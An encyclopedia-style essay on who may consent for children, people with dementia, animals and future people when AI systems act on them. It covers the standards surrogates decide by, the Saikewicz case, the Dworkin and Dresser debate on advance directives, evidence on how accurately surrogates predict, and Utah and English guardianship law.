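# Who may consent for those who cannot, when AI systems act on them or for them

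## What consent is and when another may give it

To consent is to make it permissible for someone else to do what would otherwise wrong you. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd compared consenting with promising in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996). Someone who promises takes on an obligation, whereas consent gives another person a right. Hurd later pointed out in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* that consent makes a visitor a dinner guest rather than a trespasser, and that only consent separates a football tackle from a battery.

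Young children, adults with advanced dementia, animals and people who do not yet exist cannot consent, and AI systems affect all of them. Whoever decides or answers for one of these represented parties is a surrogate. Surrogates include parents, guardians appointed by a court, and appointed agents, whom a person names in advance, usually in a power of attorney. The permission they give, called surrogate consent, often has the same practical effect as a patient's own consent, such as allowing an operation to go ahead. It is much less clear whether it has the same moral force.

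### What consent requires

Medicine has worked out the conditions of consent in the most detail, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets them out. A person consents to a particular act under a particular description, so agreeing to a cancer examination does not authorize the doctor to do anything else. The consent is valid if the person has capacity, has enough information and decides voluntarily. A substantial intervention in a capable adult's body or private life is impermissible without their valid consent, even if doctors recommend it and it would benefit the patient, unless it averts severe danger to others.

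Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. Older writing often calls it competence. Buchanan and Brock (1989), in *Deciding for others*, treated capacity as a threshold that depends on the decision. A woman may therefore have the capacity to decide who visits her but not whether to sell her house. Once she meets the threshold for a decision, someone more capable has no better claim to make it. Wrigley, in *Consent for others*, noted that no account of competence is generally accepted, and that a test of competence may miss other things that affect autonomy, such as emotional maturity.

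People also disagree about how much the person must know. Some courts have required doctors to disclose what doctors customarily disclose, others what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and others what the particular patient would find relevant given their own aims. Disclosure is not enough if the person does not understand it. Participants in clinical trials, for example, tend to overestimate how much the trial will help them, even after a plain explanation. Still, hardly anyone requires full understanding. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's influential account of autonomous choice, which *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* revises, requires only a sufficient level of understanding.

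Coercion makes consent involuntary. Most philosophers define coercion, roughly, as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they agree. Someone with only one bearable option can still consent, as when a patient must take an unpleasant drug or die. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, whose proposal is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that limited options undermine consent only when the offer itself unfairly takes some away. A care home would arguably do this if it told existing residents to accept cameras in their rooms or leave.

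### Why a surrogate's permission is a different act

The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Informed Consent, Parental Permission, and Assent in Pediatric Practice* (1995) treats consent as a response to a proposal based on one's own beliefs, values and goals. A parent who agrees to a child's operation is acting on the parent's own beliefs, values and goals, while the doctor owes the child care based on "what the patient needs, not what someone else expresses". The paper therefore calls a parent's agreement "permission" and reserves "consent" for patients. The distinction matters when someone refuses treatment. A capable adult may ordinarily refuse even life-saving treatment, but doctors should be ready to seek legal intervention when a parent's refusal puts a child at clear and substantial risk.

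One could reply that some surrogates do express the person's own will. Brock (1996), in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, compared a power of attorney for health care to a last will, because the signer has authority over their own treatment and transfers it to someone they trust.

Wrigley doubted that a patient can transfer their full decision-making authority to someone else. If an appointed agent's decisions had the same authority as the patient's own, the agent could appoint another agent, who could appoint another, until someone the patient never chose was deciding. If the agent's decisions had less authority, doctors would have no duty to respect them as they would the patient's own. The law could forbid agents to delegate their power, but they would then have less authority than the patient had. Surrogates can still have moral authority, which may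 come from their trustworthiness or their relationship to the patient, for example, but that authority is not an extension of the patient's autonomy.

Brock thought it reasonable to allow surrogates less latitude than patients. People with capacity have a right to make some poor choices about their own bodies. When a surrogate makes an apparently poor choice, it is often less clear that the patient would have wanted it.

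How much is lost when someone else consents for a person depends on what consent is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses seven rationales, with objections to each. If consent is meant to protect people from careless or overconfident professionals, or from deceit and abuse, an attentive surrogate can provide that protection, perhaps better than a frightened patient could. But if consent matters because people should govern their own lives, a surrogate can at most carry out what the person decided or would have decided, and for a newborn there is no such decision. Surrogate consent is therefore easier to defend as protection than as self-rule, which is one reason to limit it.

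Its justification has to answer three questions:

- Who has the authority to decide?
- By what standard should they decide?
- What may they never agree to?

Gerald Dworkin's *Consent, representation, and proxy consent* (1988) framed the problem as who should decide and by what criteria. Buchanan and Brock also considered when outsiders may challenge the family's authority, and whether inhumane treatments call for special limits on what a surrogate may accept.

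Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A guardian has authority because a court followed a legitimate procedure, but, as Brock observed, that procedure supplies no particular standard for the guardian's choices. The standard might be substituted judgment (choosing what the person would have chosen) or best interests (choosing what is best for them overall). Similarly, Buchanan and Brock favoured parents as surrogates because they know most and care most about their child's good. *How should we decide how to treat the child* fairly objects that knowing one's child is different from knowing what is best for the child. Someone with a very strong claim to decide may therefore still decide badly.

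Some limits apply regardless of who the surrogate is or what standard they use to decide. Before July 2024, the government of New South Wales held that no surrogate could authorise procedures before a patient's death that serve organ donation, according to *Ante‐mortem interventions for deceased donation*. Surrogates had to ensure that treatment promoted the patient's own health and well-being, and these procedures did not, so in the government's view even a patient's strong wish to donate made no difference.

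### Whose will there is to consult

The evidence available to guide surrogates varies greatly. They have the most for an adult who once had capacity, including her past values and remarks, perhaps written instructions, and her present wishes, which may contradict the rest. Someone with a profound lifelong intellectual disability has likes and dislikes but never formed a considered view of medical treatment that a surrogate could reconstruct.

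Children will develop the capacity to consent, and as adults they may object to what their surrogates decided. Some may be able to decide for themselves before adulthood. On what it called limited data, the American Academy of Pediatrics thought that adolescents, especially from the age of 14, may decide about treatment as well as adults do. Animals have present preferences but will not develop the capacity to consent. People who do not yet exist have no preferences, so anyone who speaks for them has no present or past wishes to go on.

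The line between having and lacking the capacity to consent is not always clear. Wrigley put adults whose capacity fluctuates, for example because of mental illness or addiction, in a separate group. People at various stages of cognitive decline may be able to make one decision but not another.

A party without capacity can still show agreement or refusal, which bioethicists call assent and dissent. The American Academy of Pediatrics asked doctors seeking assent to help the child understand the condition at the child's own level, explain what the tests and treatment will be like, check the child's understanding, look for undue pressure, and then ask whether the child is willing. It said doctors should not ask unless they intend to weigh the answer, and should tell the child plainly if the treatment will go ahead regardless. For US research with children, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§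 46.402 Definitions* (1983) defines assent as affirmative agreement, so failure to object is not enough.

Dissent requires less of a person than consent does and may carry more weight, which matters for any party that can pull away but cannot give valid consent. The American Academy of Pediatrics holds that a child's persistent refusal may be ethically binding, most obviously in research that cannot benefit the child directly, and that it carries considerable weight when a treatment is inessential or can safely wait. Wrigley allowed that a surrogate may override a young child who refuses a needed injection. Still, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a "no" to an intervention in the body often stands even when the person lacks the capacity or information to give a valid "yes".

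### Where AI comes in

An AI system can act on the represented party, as a monitoring camera or companion app does. It can inform the surrogate, for instance by estimating what an unconscious patient would have chosen. Or it can hold the surrogate's power to decide, which would make it an AI surrogate.

It helps to distinguish these roles because they need different justifications. A system that acts on someone may need permission, however accurate it is. Accuracy is central for a system that informs, but it does not give the system authority to decide. In practice the roles can overlap. A daughter who approves every recommendation from her mother's monitoring system without reading it is still the legal surrogate, even though the system is making the decisions.

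Even a capable adult may struggle to give informed consent when AI acts on them. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) gives the example of a voice actor who records for a text-to-speech system and agrees to the recordings' use in audiobooks. The trained model could later produce hate speech or a political endorsement in the actor's voice, and no one can list all such uses in advance. Withdrawing consent is also hard, since removing a recording's influence may mean retraining the model, and traces may remain even then. A parent who consents for a child faces the same unknowns, but the child lives with the results. The difficulty is greatest for open-ended generative systems. It is smaller for a fall detector that stores no recordings, because a surrogate can describe what the detector does, monitor it and switch it off.

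Many AI decisions do not rest on consent. A public agency that scores families to decide which of them to investigate typically relies on its legal powers rather than the families' consent. Pistilli and Trevelin pointed out that European data protection law has recognised legal grounds other than consent for processing personal data since at least 1995. Governments were also acting without each person's consent long before AI. For example, they change traffic rules, with large effects on who gets hurt, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody thinks each citizen must agree first.

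A surrogate's consent therefore matters only where the represented party's own consent would, that is, where a capable adult in the same position would be entitled to refuse. In those cases someone has to decide for the party who cannot, which raises questions of authority, standard and limits. Where a capable adult would have no right to refuse, a guardian's consent makes no difference. A risk score, for example, may still be inaccurate, unfair or unlawful, and a parent may have good reason to fight it on those grounds, but not on the ground that no one consented.

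The test works well for living people and less well for animals and future people. It is hard to say what a capable adult in a cow's position would be entitled to refuse. Living citizens do not individually consent to long-term public decisions, so future people, who cannot consent, may have a claim to representation more than to consent.

Four imagined cases cover the range:

- A woman with dementia lives in a care home where an AI system watches her room and alerts the staff when she falls or wanders. She guarded her privacy all her life, and some evenings she hangs a cardigan over the camera.
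- A nine-year-old boy talks every night to an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend and remembers what he tells it. His parents accepted the terms of service, and he would be upset to lose it.
- An automated system controls a dairy cow's feed, milking and movement between pens, using readings from a sensor on her collar. She can walk up to the milking robot or hang back, but the only permission anyone sought was that of the farmer who owns her.
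- A government follows an AI system's advice today on where to build sea defences, and people born in 2100 will live behind them or without them. Nobody can ask those people anything, and they have left no record or gesture to interpret.

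## The standards a surrogate decides by

Suppose the woman with dementia has a daughter who must decide whether to keep the camera in her mother's room. The daughter could ask what her mother would have said about it before the illness, what is best for her mother now, or what her mother means by hanging a cardigan over the camera. Each question reflects a different standard for surrogates, and the three standards can lead to different decisions.

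### Three standards and their usual order

Under substituted judgment, the daughter tries to choose what her mother would have chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* bases this standard on respect for autonomy. Even after a patient loses capacity, doctors can defer to the decision she would have made, as far as anyone can reconstruct it. The daughter would have to give weight to her mother's lifelong guardedness, even if she herself thinks the added safety justifies a camera.

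Under the best-interests standard, which rests on the duty to benefit people, the daughter chooses what is best for her mother overall. Courts have mostly used this standard when they knew little about the person, so they have asked what a reasonable person would want and looked to general goods such as comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of lost abilities. But the standard can also take account of the individual. If the camera distresses her mother, it is bad for her in that respect, whatever a reasonable person would think. The daughter may still decide that the camera is in her mother's best interests because the risk of a broken hip outweighs the distress. Under substituted judgment, she would consider only how her mother would have weighed the two herself.

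The "best interpretation of will and preferences" standard comes from *General comment No. 1* (2014), in which the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets the UN disability convention. The committee rejected the best interests standard for adults, as part of a wider demand that states replace guardianship with support for people's own decisions. It said that if serious efforts fail to establish what someone wants, others should act on the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences, which does not require imagining a capable version of the person. The committee also asked states to recognise non-verbal ways of expressing a preference, so the cardigan would count directly.

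It is less clear what makes an interpretation the best one. The phrase entered the text after a Canadian disability organisation pointed out that some interpretations are better than others even when none is certain. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, argued against equating "best" with "most accurate", because interpreting people can change what they want. A carer who asks the woman about the camera every evening might help her form a view or wear her down, and could report her preference accurately in either case. Skowron therefore wanted to judge the process of interpretation, partly by whether it respects the person's rights under the convention. This helps when the person can still respond, but interpreters of an unconscious patient have only her past to go on, so their task looks much like substituted judgment.

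Law and medical ethics usually put the two older standards in an order, with the person's own instructions ahead of both:

1. Follow the instructions the person left while capable, called an advance directive.
2. If there are none, or they do not settle the matter, use substituted judgment.
3. If the person never had capacity, or nobody knows enough about their values, use best interests.

Instructions come first because they record a decision the person actually made. Substituted judgment comes next because the surrogate still decides by the person's own values. When there are no such values to apply, the surrogate must still act for the person's benefit. Not every legal system separates these steps. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* notes that UK legislation combines substituted judgment with best interests.

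### A man who had never had capacity

Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and had lived in Massachusetts state institutions since 1923. He had an IQ of 10 and communicated by gestures and grunts. In April 1976 doctors diagnosed him with acute leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered him a 30–40% chance of remission, which would probably last between two and thirteen months. Without it he would die within weeks or months, probably without pain. Most patients who can choose for themselves accept the chemotherapy.

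A judge ordered doctors not to give the treatment, and the state's highest court agreed that July. Saikewicz died in September. Liacos (1977) later set out the court's reasons in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*. The court held that the right decision was the one Saikewicz would have made if he were competent, but "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual".

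The court added that qualification because Saikewicz would have experienced the treatment very differently from most patients. He would have felt sick and frightened, and staff might have had to restrain him for the infusions. His court-appointed temporary guardian observed that other patients know the reason for their pain, and that hope makes it tolerable. Saikewicz would not have understood why he was in pain.

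This is a humane concern, but the court's question has no clear answer. With ordinary capacity, Saikewicz would have had language and schooling, perhaps a religion or a family, and probably would not have spent five decades in institutions. He might have fought for every extra month of life, or he might have hated hospitals. We can't tell from the actual man which he would have done. The woman in the care home is different because she had capacity for most of her life, and people remember what she was like.

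Taking Saikewicz's incapacity into account does not solve the problem. The imagined chooser now understands chemotherapy and is deciding for a man who cannot. He has to ask how bad the fear and pain would be for that man, and whether a few more months would be worth it. Anyone carefully deciding in Saikewicz's best interests would ask the same questions. The temporary guardian had recommended against treatment on the ground that withholding it was in his best interests.

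The court preferred substituted judgment largely for reasons of equality. If capable adults may refuse a burdensome treatment, forcing it on every adult who lacks capacity gives those adults a lower status. Liacos also denied that the choices of most patients could settle what should happen to Saikewicz. Both points are sound, but neither requires imagining what Saikewicz would choose if he were competent. Liacos himself wrote that treatment is not always in an incapable person's best interests.

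Asking what a person would have chosen is also dangerous when the question has no answer, because a surrogate can supply whichever answer suits. It is easy to attribute generosity to someone who has never been able to express a view. Liacos traced substituted judgment to an English case of 1816, in which a court used it to authorise a gift from the estate of a man who lacked capacity. He also cited a Kentucky court that in 1969 allowed surgeons to transplant a kidney from a man who lacked capacity. That court thought the transplant would benefit both donor and recipient, and presumed that the donor would have agreed if competent.

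Someone who has never had capacity may still care deeply about particular people or activities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient whose treatment options would affect her relationships, or her ability to go on painting or dancing. Her surrogate should try to see the choice from her point of view. But her attachments do not settle the choice, because she may not realise that one thing she values would destroy much else she values. The decision is still based on her best interests, but it draws heavily on what she cares about. The nine-year-old's attachment to his AI companion could count in the same way.

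### Whether earlier wishes bind a contented patient

Substituted judgment works best for a patient who once had capacity and is now unconscious, since she has no present wishes that could conflict with her earlier ones. A patient with dementia may have such wishes. The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and struck a visiting medical student as remarkably happy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that, before her illness, she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she now needed antibiotics to survive, following the directive would mean withholding them, even though she seems happy.

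In a paper that predates his discussion of Margo, Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, gave an argument on which her directive would bind:

1. The woman who signed and the woman who is now ill are the same person, so the directive governs her own life.
2. Autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own convictions.
3. A person with serious dementia has lost the general ability to do this, so her present wishes are not an exercise of autonomy.
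4. Only a fresh exercise of autonomy can cancel an earlier one.

Her autonomy therefore requires doctors to withhold treatment, even if she now pleads for it. Dworkin called such consequences "austere". He accepted that we might be unable to refuse her, or might have other good reasons to treat her, but thought that doing so would still violate her autonomy.

To support the second premise, Dworkin pointed out that we respect choices that are plainly not in the chooser's interests. People smoke while wishing they didn't, and a patient may give up a treatment so that someone else can have it. Autonomy therefore cannot be valuable only because people know what is good for them.

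Dworkin defended the fourth premise with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions but begs for one when he needs it. If the man is in his right mind, doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his decision. But if an accident has left him temporarily deranged, and he will be appalled on recovering to learn that he had a transfusion, Dworkin thought that giving it would violate his autonomy.

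This example may depend on the man's later horror. Dworkin replied that we would give blood to a clear-headed man who begged for it even if we knew he would regret it tomorrow. This shows that future regret is not enough to override a plea, but not that we should ignore a deranged man's plea when he will never regret the transfusion. A patient with permanent dementia is in the same position, because she will never recover and regret her treatment.

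The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument about welfare that Dworkin added later. People have experiential interests, such as enjoying music, and critical interests in what they value coming about. A sailor may want his wooden boat to outlast him, and it makes sense to look after it for his sake after he dies. In the same way, Margo's interest in avoiding what she saw as an undignified end could remain after she has forgotten it.

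Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, rejected this conclusion. In 1986 she argued that a surrogate has to decide how the patient's life should go from now on, and cannot make up for the frustration of interests the patient no longer has. She also doubted that someone whose psychology has changed drastically is still the same person. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she held that caregivers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Her presentation *Advance Care Planning* gave further reasons to limit directives: people face barriers to an informed choice, they predict life with dementia badly, and the directives may harm people living with the condition. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she appealed to the duty to protect people with disabilities.

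Dworkin acknowledged that much of his argument fails if dementia produces a new person, but Dresser's conclusion does not depend on that claim. The philosopher Jeff McMahan held that a patient can remain the same person yet have much less reason to share her earlier self's concerns, because the psychological connections between them are so weak. He still thought the earlier interests should prevail in severe dementia. The opposing intuition is that a person's life includes her past and future as well as her present. The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* argues that we would hardly think of ourselves as persons without memory and anticipation linking the years, and that judging only a patient's present quality of life threatens respect for persons.

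How much dementia has taken from the patient also matters. Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, pointed out that someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still value her family, or believe in helping others, while being too confused to act on these values. By Dworkin's test, she lacks autonomy. Jaworska would have a surrogate help the patient live by her current values. This seems right, since we help people with physical disabilities carry out their plans without doubting that the plans are theirs. For a patient who enjoys things but no longer values anything, Jaworska argued that survival matters more than a well-shaped life story, because a period of senility can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life. Dworkin could answer that each person should judge how much damage it does to their own life.

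Dresser's point about prediction may be the most useful in practice, because whether it applies depends on why the patient signed. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, and she is not, her reason for the directive no longer holds. If she did not want her life to end in dementia however pleasant it felt, her happiness does not show that she was wrong. Directives would be easier to apply if people wrote down their reasons.

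Dworkin's argument also applies only to patients who made an actual decision about the situation they are now in. The woman in the care home guarded her privacy but, as far as anyone knows, never considered cameras. Dworkin would therefore treat her old habits as evidence of her best interests. On his view, most substituted judgments do not carry out the patient's autonomous choice, which removes the usual reason for placing them above best interests.

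### How well surrogates predict

Substituted judgment also requires surrogates to know what the patient would choose. Researchers usually test this by describing a medical scenario, such as a coma after a stroke, to a person who still has capacity and asking whether they would want a particular treatment. They separately ask the likely surrogate to predict that person's answer.

In 2006 David Shalowitz and two colleagues published a systematic review of 16 such studies. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises the results. The studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and the surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

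*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives a 95% confidence interval of 63–72% for the same review's overall figure. It also reports that surrogates were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's current health, but only 58% of the time about treatment in dementia.

Later work has found broadly similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, found a median agreement of 71% in studies that reported percentages, with a range from 33% to 100%. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* describes another systematic review, which found low to moderate accuracy. Surrogates did better in extreme scenarios and when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment.

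The evidence is mixed on whether earlier discussions between patients and their families help surrogates predict what the patient would want. The 2006 review found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew* (2025) notes that such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If so, talking may make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate. But the 2024 review includes one study in which earlier discussion was associated with markedly better predictions, and another in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher.

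The 68% accuracy in the 2006 review is well above the 50% that a coin toss would achieve on yes-or-no answers. If chance means a coin toss, this contradicts some writers' claim that surrogates do no better than chance. The 58% figure for dementia is closer to 50%.

There is better support for the claim in studies that use kappa, a statistic that compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if patients and surrogates gave their answers independently:

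κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a test in which 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered hypothetical strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer 96% of the time. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted "yes" equally often, so their answers would have matched about 95.1% of the time by chance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Here it was (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. The study's lowest kappa, −0.02, was for a question about joining a research trial.

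These surrogates knew what most people want but mostly failed to spot the exceptions, so a low kappa does not mean that they were guessing. Five of the 200 patients would have refused the drug, and their surrogates identified one. In another scenario, 19 patients wanted a procedure to remove the clot, and their surrogates identified two. Predicting the majority's answer for every patient would have been more accurate than the surrogates in both scenarios. Shalowitz and colleagues likewise found that a crude rule based on what most Americans want did about as well as surrogates. Missing the exceptions is a serious weakness, because substituted judgment is most valuable for people whose wishes are unusual.

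Patients' preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care were stable over time. A surrogate who knew exactly what a patient wanted years ago could therefore be wrong about what she wanted just before losing capacity. But these changes do not explain most of the errors in the prediction studies, where surrogates predicted answers that patients gave in the same study. They are a bigger problem for old directives than for surrogates, since a relative may have noticed a change of mind that the document does not record.

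Surrogates' own values may also influence their decisions. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in *JAMA Network Open* with nearly 6,000 participants. Each considered two unconscious 85-year-olds with a sudden, severe illness, one of whom had dementia. Participants endorsed life-sustaining treatment for 21.5% of the patients with dementia and 39.8% of the others. Even when the patient had requested this treatment in a directive, participants were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia. Participants who would want the treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it.

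The participants recommended what a surrogate should do, so the study did not measure how well anyone predicts. The scenarios also did not specify the patient's chance of survival or the severity of the dementia, and some participants may have assumed that a patient with dementia had less to gain. The result for directives is still troubling, because a written request for treatment, the clearest evidence a surrogate could have, did not remove the gap.

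### How much the errors count against substituted judgment

Defenders of substituted judgment usually give it priority because it lets the patient's values govern. If surrogates are wrong about a third of the time, it often fails to do that, and doctors should not treat a surrogate's answer as the patient's own. The case for priority is weakest where surrogates predict least accurately, and dementia appears, from the figures, to be one such area.

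But some of the errors may come from surrogates who were applying a different standard. In one study that *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites, 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of 26 experienced surrogates said they would not use a statistical tool to predict a patient's choice because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. Such surrogates may predict badly partly because they seldom try to predict. The better results under explicit instructions fit that explanation.

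The studies also cannot measure exactly what the standard requires. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody can check a real substituted judgment. The patient cannot confirm it while she lacks capacity, and she may die without regaining it. If she recovers, her illness may have changed her views. Researchers therefore compare predictions with the answers that people who have capacity give to hypothetical questions. That is a reasonable substitute, but someone imagining a coma may answer differently from someone who has just heard a diagnosis. Real surrogates also decide under stress and grief, so they may do worse than the studies suggest.

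A surrogate who decided by the patient's best interests would still face uncertainty about what she cares about. In many of these decisions no option is medically best, and the right choice depends on how she would weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. Giving the decision to doctors would probably not help, since they predict patients' wishes less accurately than relatives do. Hospitals can go wrong even when patients have said what they want. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in medical records matched patients' stated preferences only 30.2% of the time.

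The errors are a good reason to match the standard to the evidence. If the daughter remembers her mother refusing a camera in her own home, she has grounds for a substituted judgment. If she knows only that her mother was a private person, she should weigh that with other considerations, such as the falls and the cardigan. If she doesn't know what her mother would have said, she should be free to admit it and decide by her mother's best interests.

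## Guardianship law and who gets the power to decide

The daughter may know what her mother thinks of cameras but still have no legal power to refuse one. If her mother never appointed anyone to decide for her, the daughter could probably do so in Utah. In England, the care home's staff would usually decide, but they would have to consult the daughter, among others.

An adult's surrogate can get authority in three ways. The adult can appoint an agent while she has capacity, a statute can empower her relatives in a fixed order of priority, or a court can appoint a guardian. Appointing an agent gives her the most control, but it only helps people who plan ahead.

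### Utah's list of relatives

In 2025 Utah enacted a version of the Uniform Law Commission's 2023 model act on health care decisions. Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, in force since January 2026, presumes that every adult has capacity. A surrogate usually gains power only after a doctor or another qualified clinician has examined the person and signed a finding that she lacks capacity. Relatives and surrogates cannot make this finding, so the daughter could not take control by declaring her mother incapable.

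If no appointed agent or guardian is available, a default surrogate may act. Utah gives priority in this order:

1. an adult the person has chosen without signing a power of attorney
2. her spouse, unless they are separated or divorcing
3. an adult child or a parent
4. a partner who has lived with her for at least a year
5. an adult brother or sister
6. an adult grandchild or a grandparent
7. someone who has routinely helped her make decisions over the past six months
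8. a stepchild she helped to raise
9. another adult who has shown special care for her and knows her values
10. a physician who is not treating her, if the institution can find nobody else and its ethics committee agrees

Default surrogates can act quickly because their decisions need no judge's approval. But their order of priority mostly follows kinship, which is only a rough guide to who knows and cares about the patient. A son she has not seen for years outranks her closest friend. Utah law partly addresses this by letting clinicians pass over a relative who is unwilling or unable to serve, and by letting the majority decide when several children disagree. The patient can also disqualify a default surrogate by word or gesture, even after she has lost the capacity to sign a directive.

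Appointed agents and default surrogates have a fiduciary duty to use their power for the patient's benefit, not their own. They must follow her instructions and any other wishes they know of or can reasonably discover. They may decide by her best interests only when her instructions and wishes don't settle the question, and they must then give "primary consideration" to what she is communicating now, including nonverbally. A surrogate who knows what the patient wants therefore has no general power to overrule her for her own good.

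When nobody on the list is suitable, or the decision is one that a default surrogate may not make, someone can ask a court to appoint a guardian. The commission's model guardianship law is the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act of 2017. It incorporates many standards from a 2011 national conference, according to David English's *The Fourth National Guardianship Symposium*. Under the model act, a court needs clear and convincing evidence that the adult cannot meet essential needs for health, safety or self-care, even with support, and that no less restrictive arrangement would meet those needs. The court should grant only the powers her limitations require, and must explain why a limited guardianship would not be enough before it grants a full one. The guardian must make the decision the adult would have made, unless that would unreasonably harm her.

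In Utah, an appointed agent's health care decisions prevail over a guardian's unless a court orders otherwise, and a guardian may disregard the patient's directive only if the court expressly permits it.

### England and Wales have no such list

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 covers people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. An adult can appoint an agent through a lasting power of attorney, and the Court of Protection can make a decision itself or appoint a guardian, called a deputy. But being someone's spouse or child carries no general power to decide for them.

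Whoever is providing the care makes most everyday decisions. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, explains that the Act gives people a legal right to take certain steps in someone's care and treatment if they act in that person's best interests. A care worker can therefore help a woman with dementia to wash without anyone consenting on the woman's behalf. The Act protects the worker from liability, except for carelessness, if the worker took reasonable steps to check the woman's capacity and reasonably believed that the help was in the woman's best interests.

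The Act does not define best interests. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005) point to the wide range of decisions it covers. Section 4 instead sets out how to reach a decision. The decision-maker must weigh all the relevant circumstances, without relying merely on the person's age, appearance or condition, and must:

- consider whether she might regain capacity, and when
- help her take part in the decision as far as practicable
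- consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote down while she had capacity
- consider the beliefs and values that would have influenced her
- consult her carers, people with an interest in her welfare, and any appointed agent or deputy, where this is practicable and appropriate

Section 4 does not rank these considerations, so a decision-maker who concludes that a person would have refused something may still go ahead with it in her best interests. In Utah, a surrogate who reached the same conclusion would normally have to refuse it.

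The English approach spares families from going to court over everyday care, such as baths and meals. Its weakness is that the person deciding may work for the organisation that benefits from the decision.

### The demand to replace surrogates with support

Both systems conflict with the UN disability committee's reading of Article 12 of the disability convention, which gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognises. The committee argued that a lack of mental capacity never justifies removing someone's legal capacity. It concluded that states should replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides, with supported decision-making.

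In supported decision-making, a person chooses helpers who explain her options or help her communicate, but she makes the decision herself. Utah has adopted part of this idea by treating a patient who can understand and communicate a decision with such help as having capacity, so no surrogate is needed. For example, the woman in the care home might not follow a description of the monitoring system but might have a clear opinion once a nurse showed her the picture from her room.

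Support of this kind could spare many people a guardian they do not need. But a helper who chooses what to explain can steer the decision while appearing only to assist. The main objection is that some people, such as a woman in a coma, cannot express any will even with help, so there is no decision to support. Under the committee's "best interpretation" standard, an interpreter chooses her treatment. Calling this support does not reduce the interpreter's power, and it could make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad choice.

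A defender of the committee can reply that the change still matters because the woman would keep her legal standing in every other part of her life, and the interpreter could not simply replace her wishes with a view of what is good for her. But a narrow guardianship in which the guardian must follow the person's wishes would secure most of these gains.

Even proposals to abolish guardianship tend to keep someone in a surrogate's role. English describes a 2021 speech in which the law professor Israel Doron set out the case for improving guardianship and then the case for ending it. He proposed replacing guardians with "legal caretakers", who would share decisions with the person without taking away her legal capacity. People could nominate their own caretaker, but anyone who had not would get a family member or a public caretaker. Colombia, which abolished adult guardianship in 2019, still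 allows judges to assign supporters to people who cannot express their will by any means.

Governments also dispute what Article 12 requires. When Australia ratified the convention, it declared that it understood the convention to permit substitute decision-making as a last resort. Reform in the United States has mostly kept guardianship as a last resort too. The 2021 conference at which Doron spoke recommended more supported decision-making and more limited guardianships, and raised the possibility of eliminating full guardianship, but did not call for an end to all guardianship. *Adult Guardianship*, a policy statement from AARP, the organisation for older Americans, urges states to adopt the 2017 act and to use guardianship only when nothing less restrictive will meet the person's needs.

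### How well the safeguards work

Under the 2017 act, guardians must report to the court within 60 days of appointment and at least once a year after that. The court can remove a guardian who neglects these duties, and the adult can ask it to change or end the guardianship.

Utah protects agents and default surrogates from liability for decisions they make in a good-faith effort to follow the rules, which weakens damages as a restraint on them. Fewer relatives might agree to serve without this protection, but with it, the usual remedy for an honest mistake is a court order stopping the decision. The law is harsher on deliberate misconduct. Someone who forges a directive, or coerces a person into making one, owes at least $25,000. A hospital that intentionally ignores a patient's instruction owes the patient at least $50,000.

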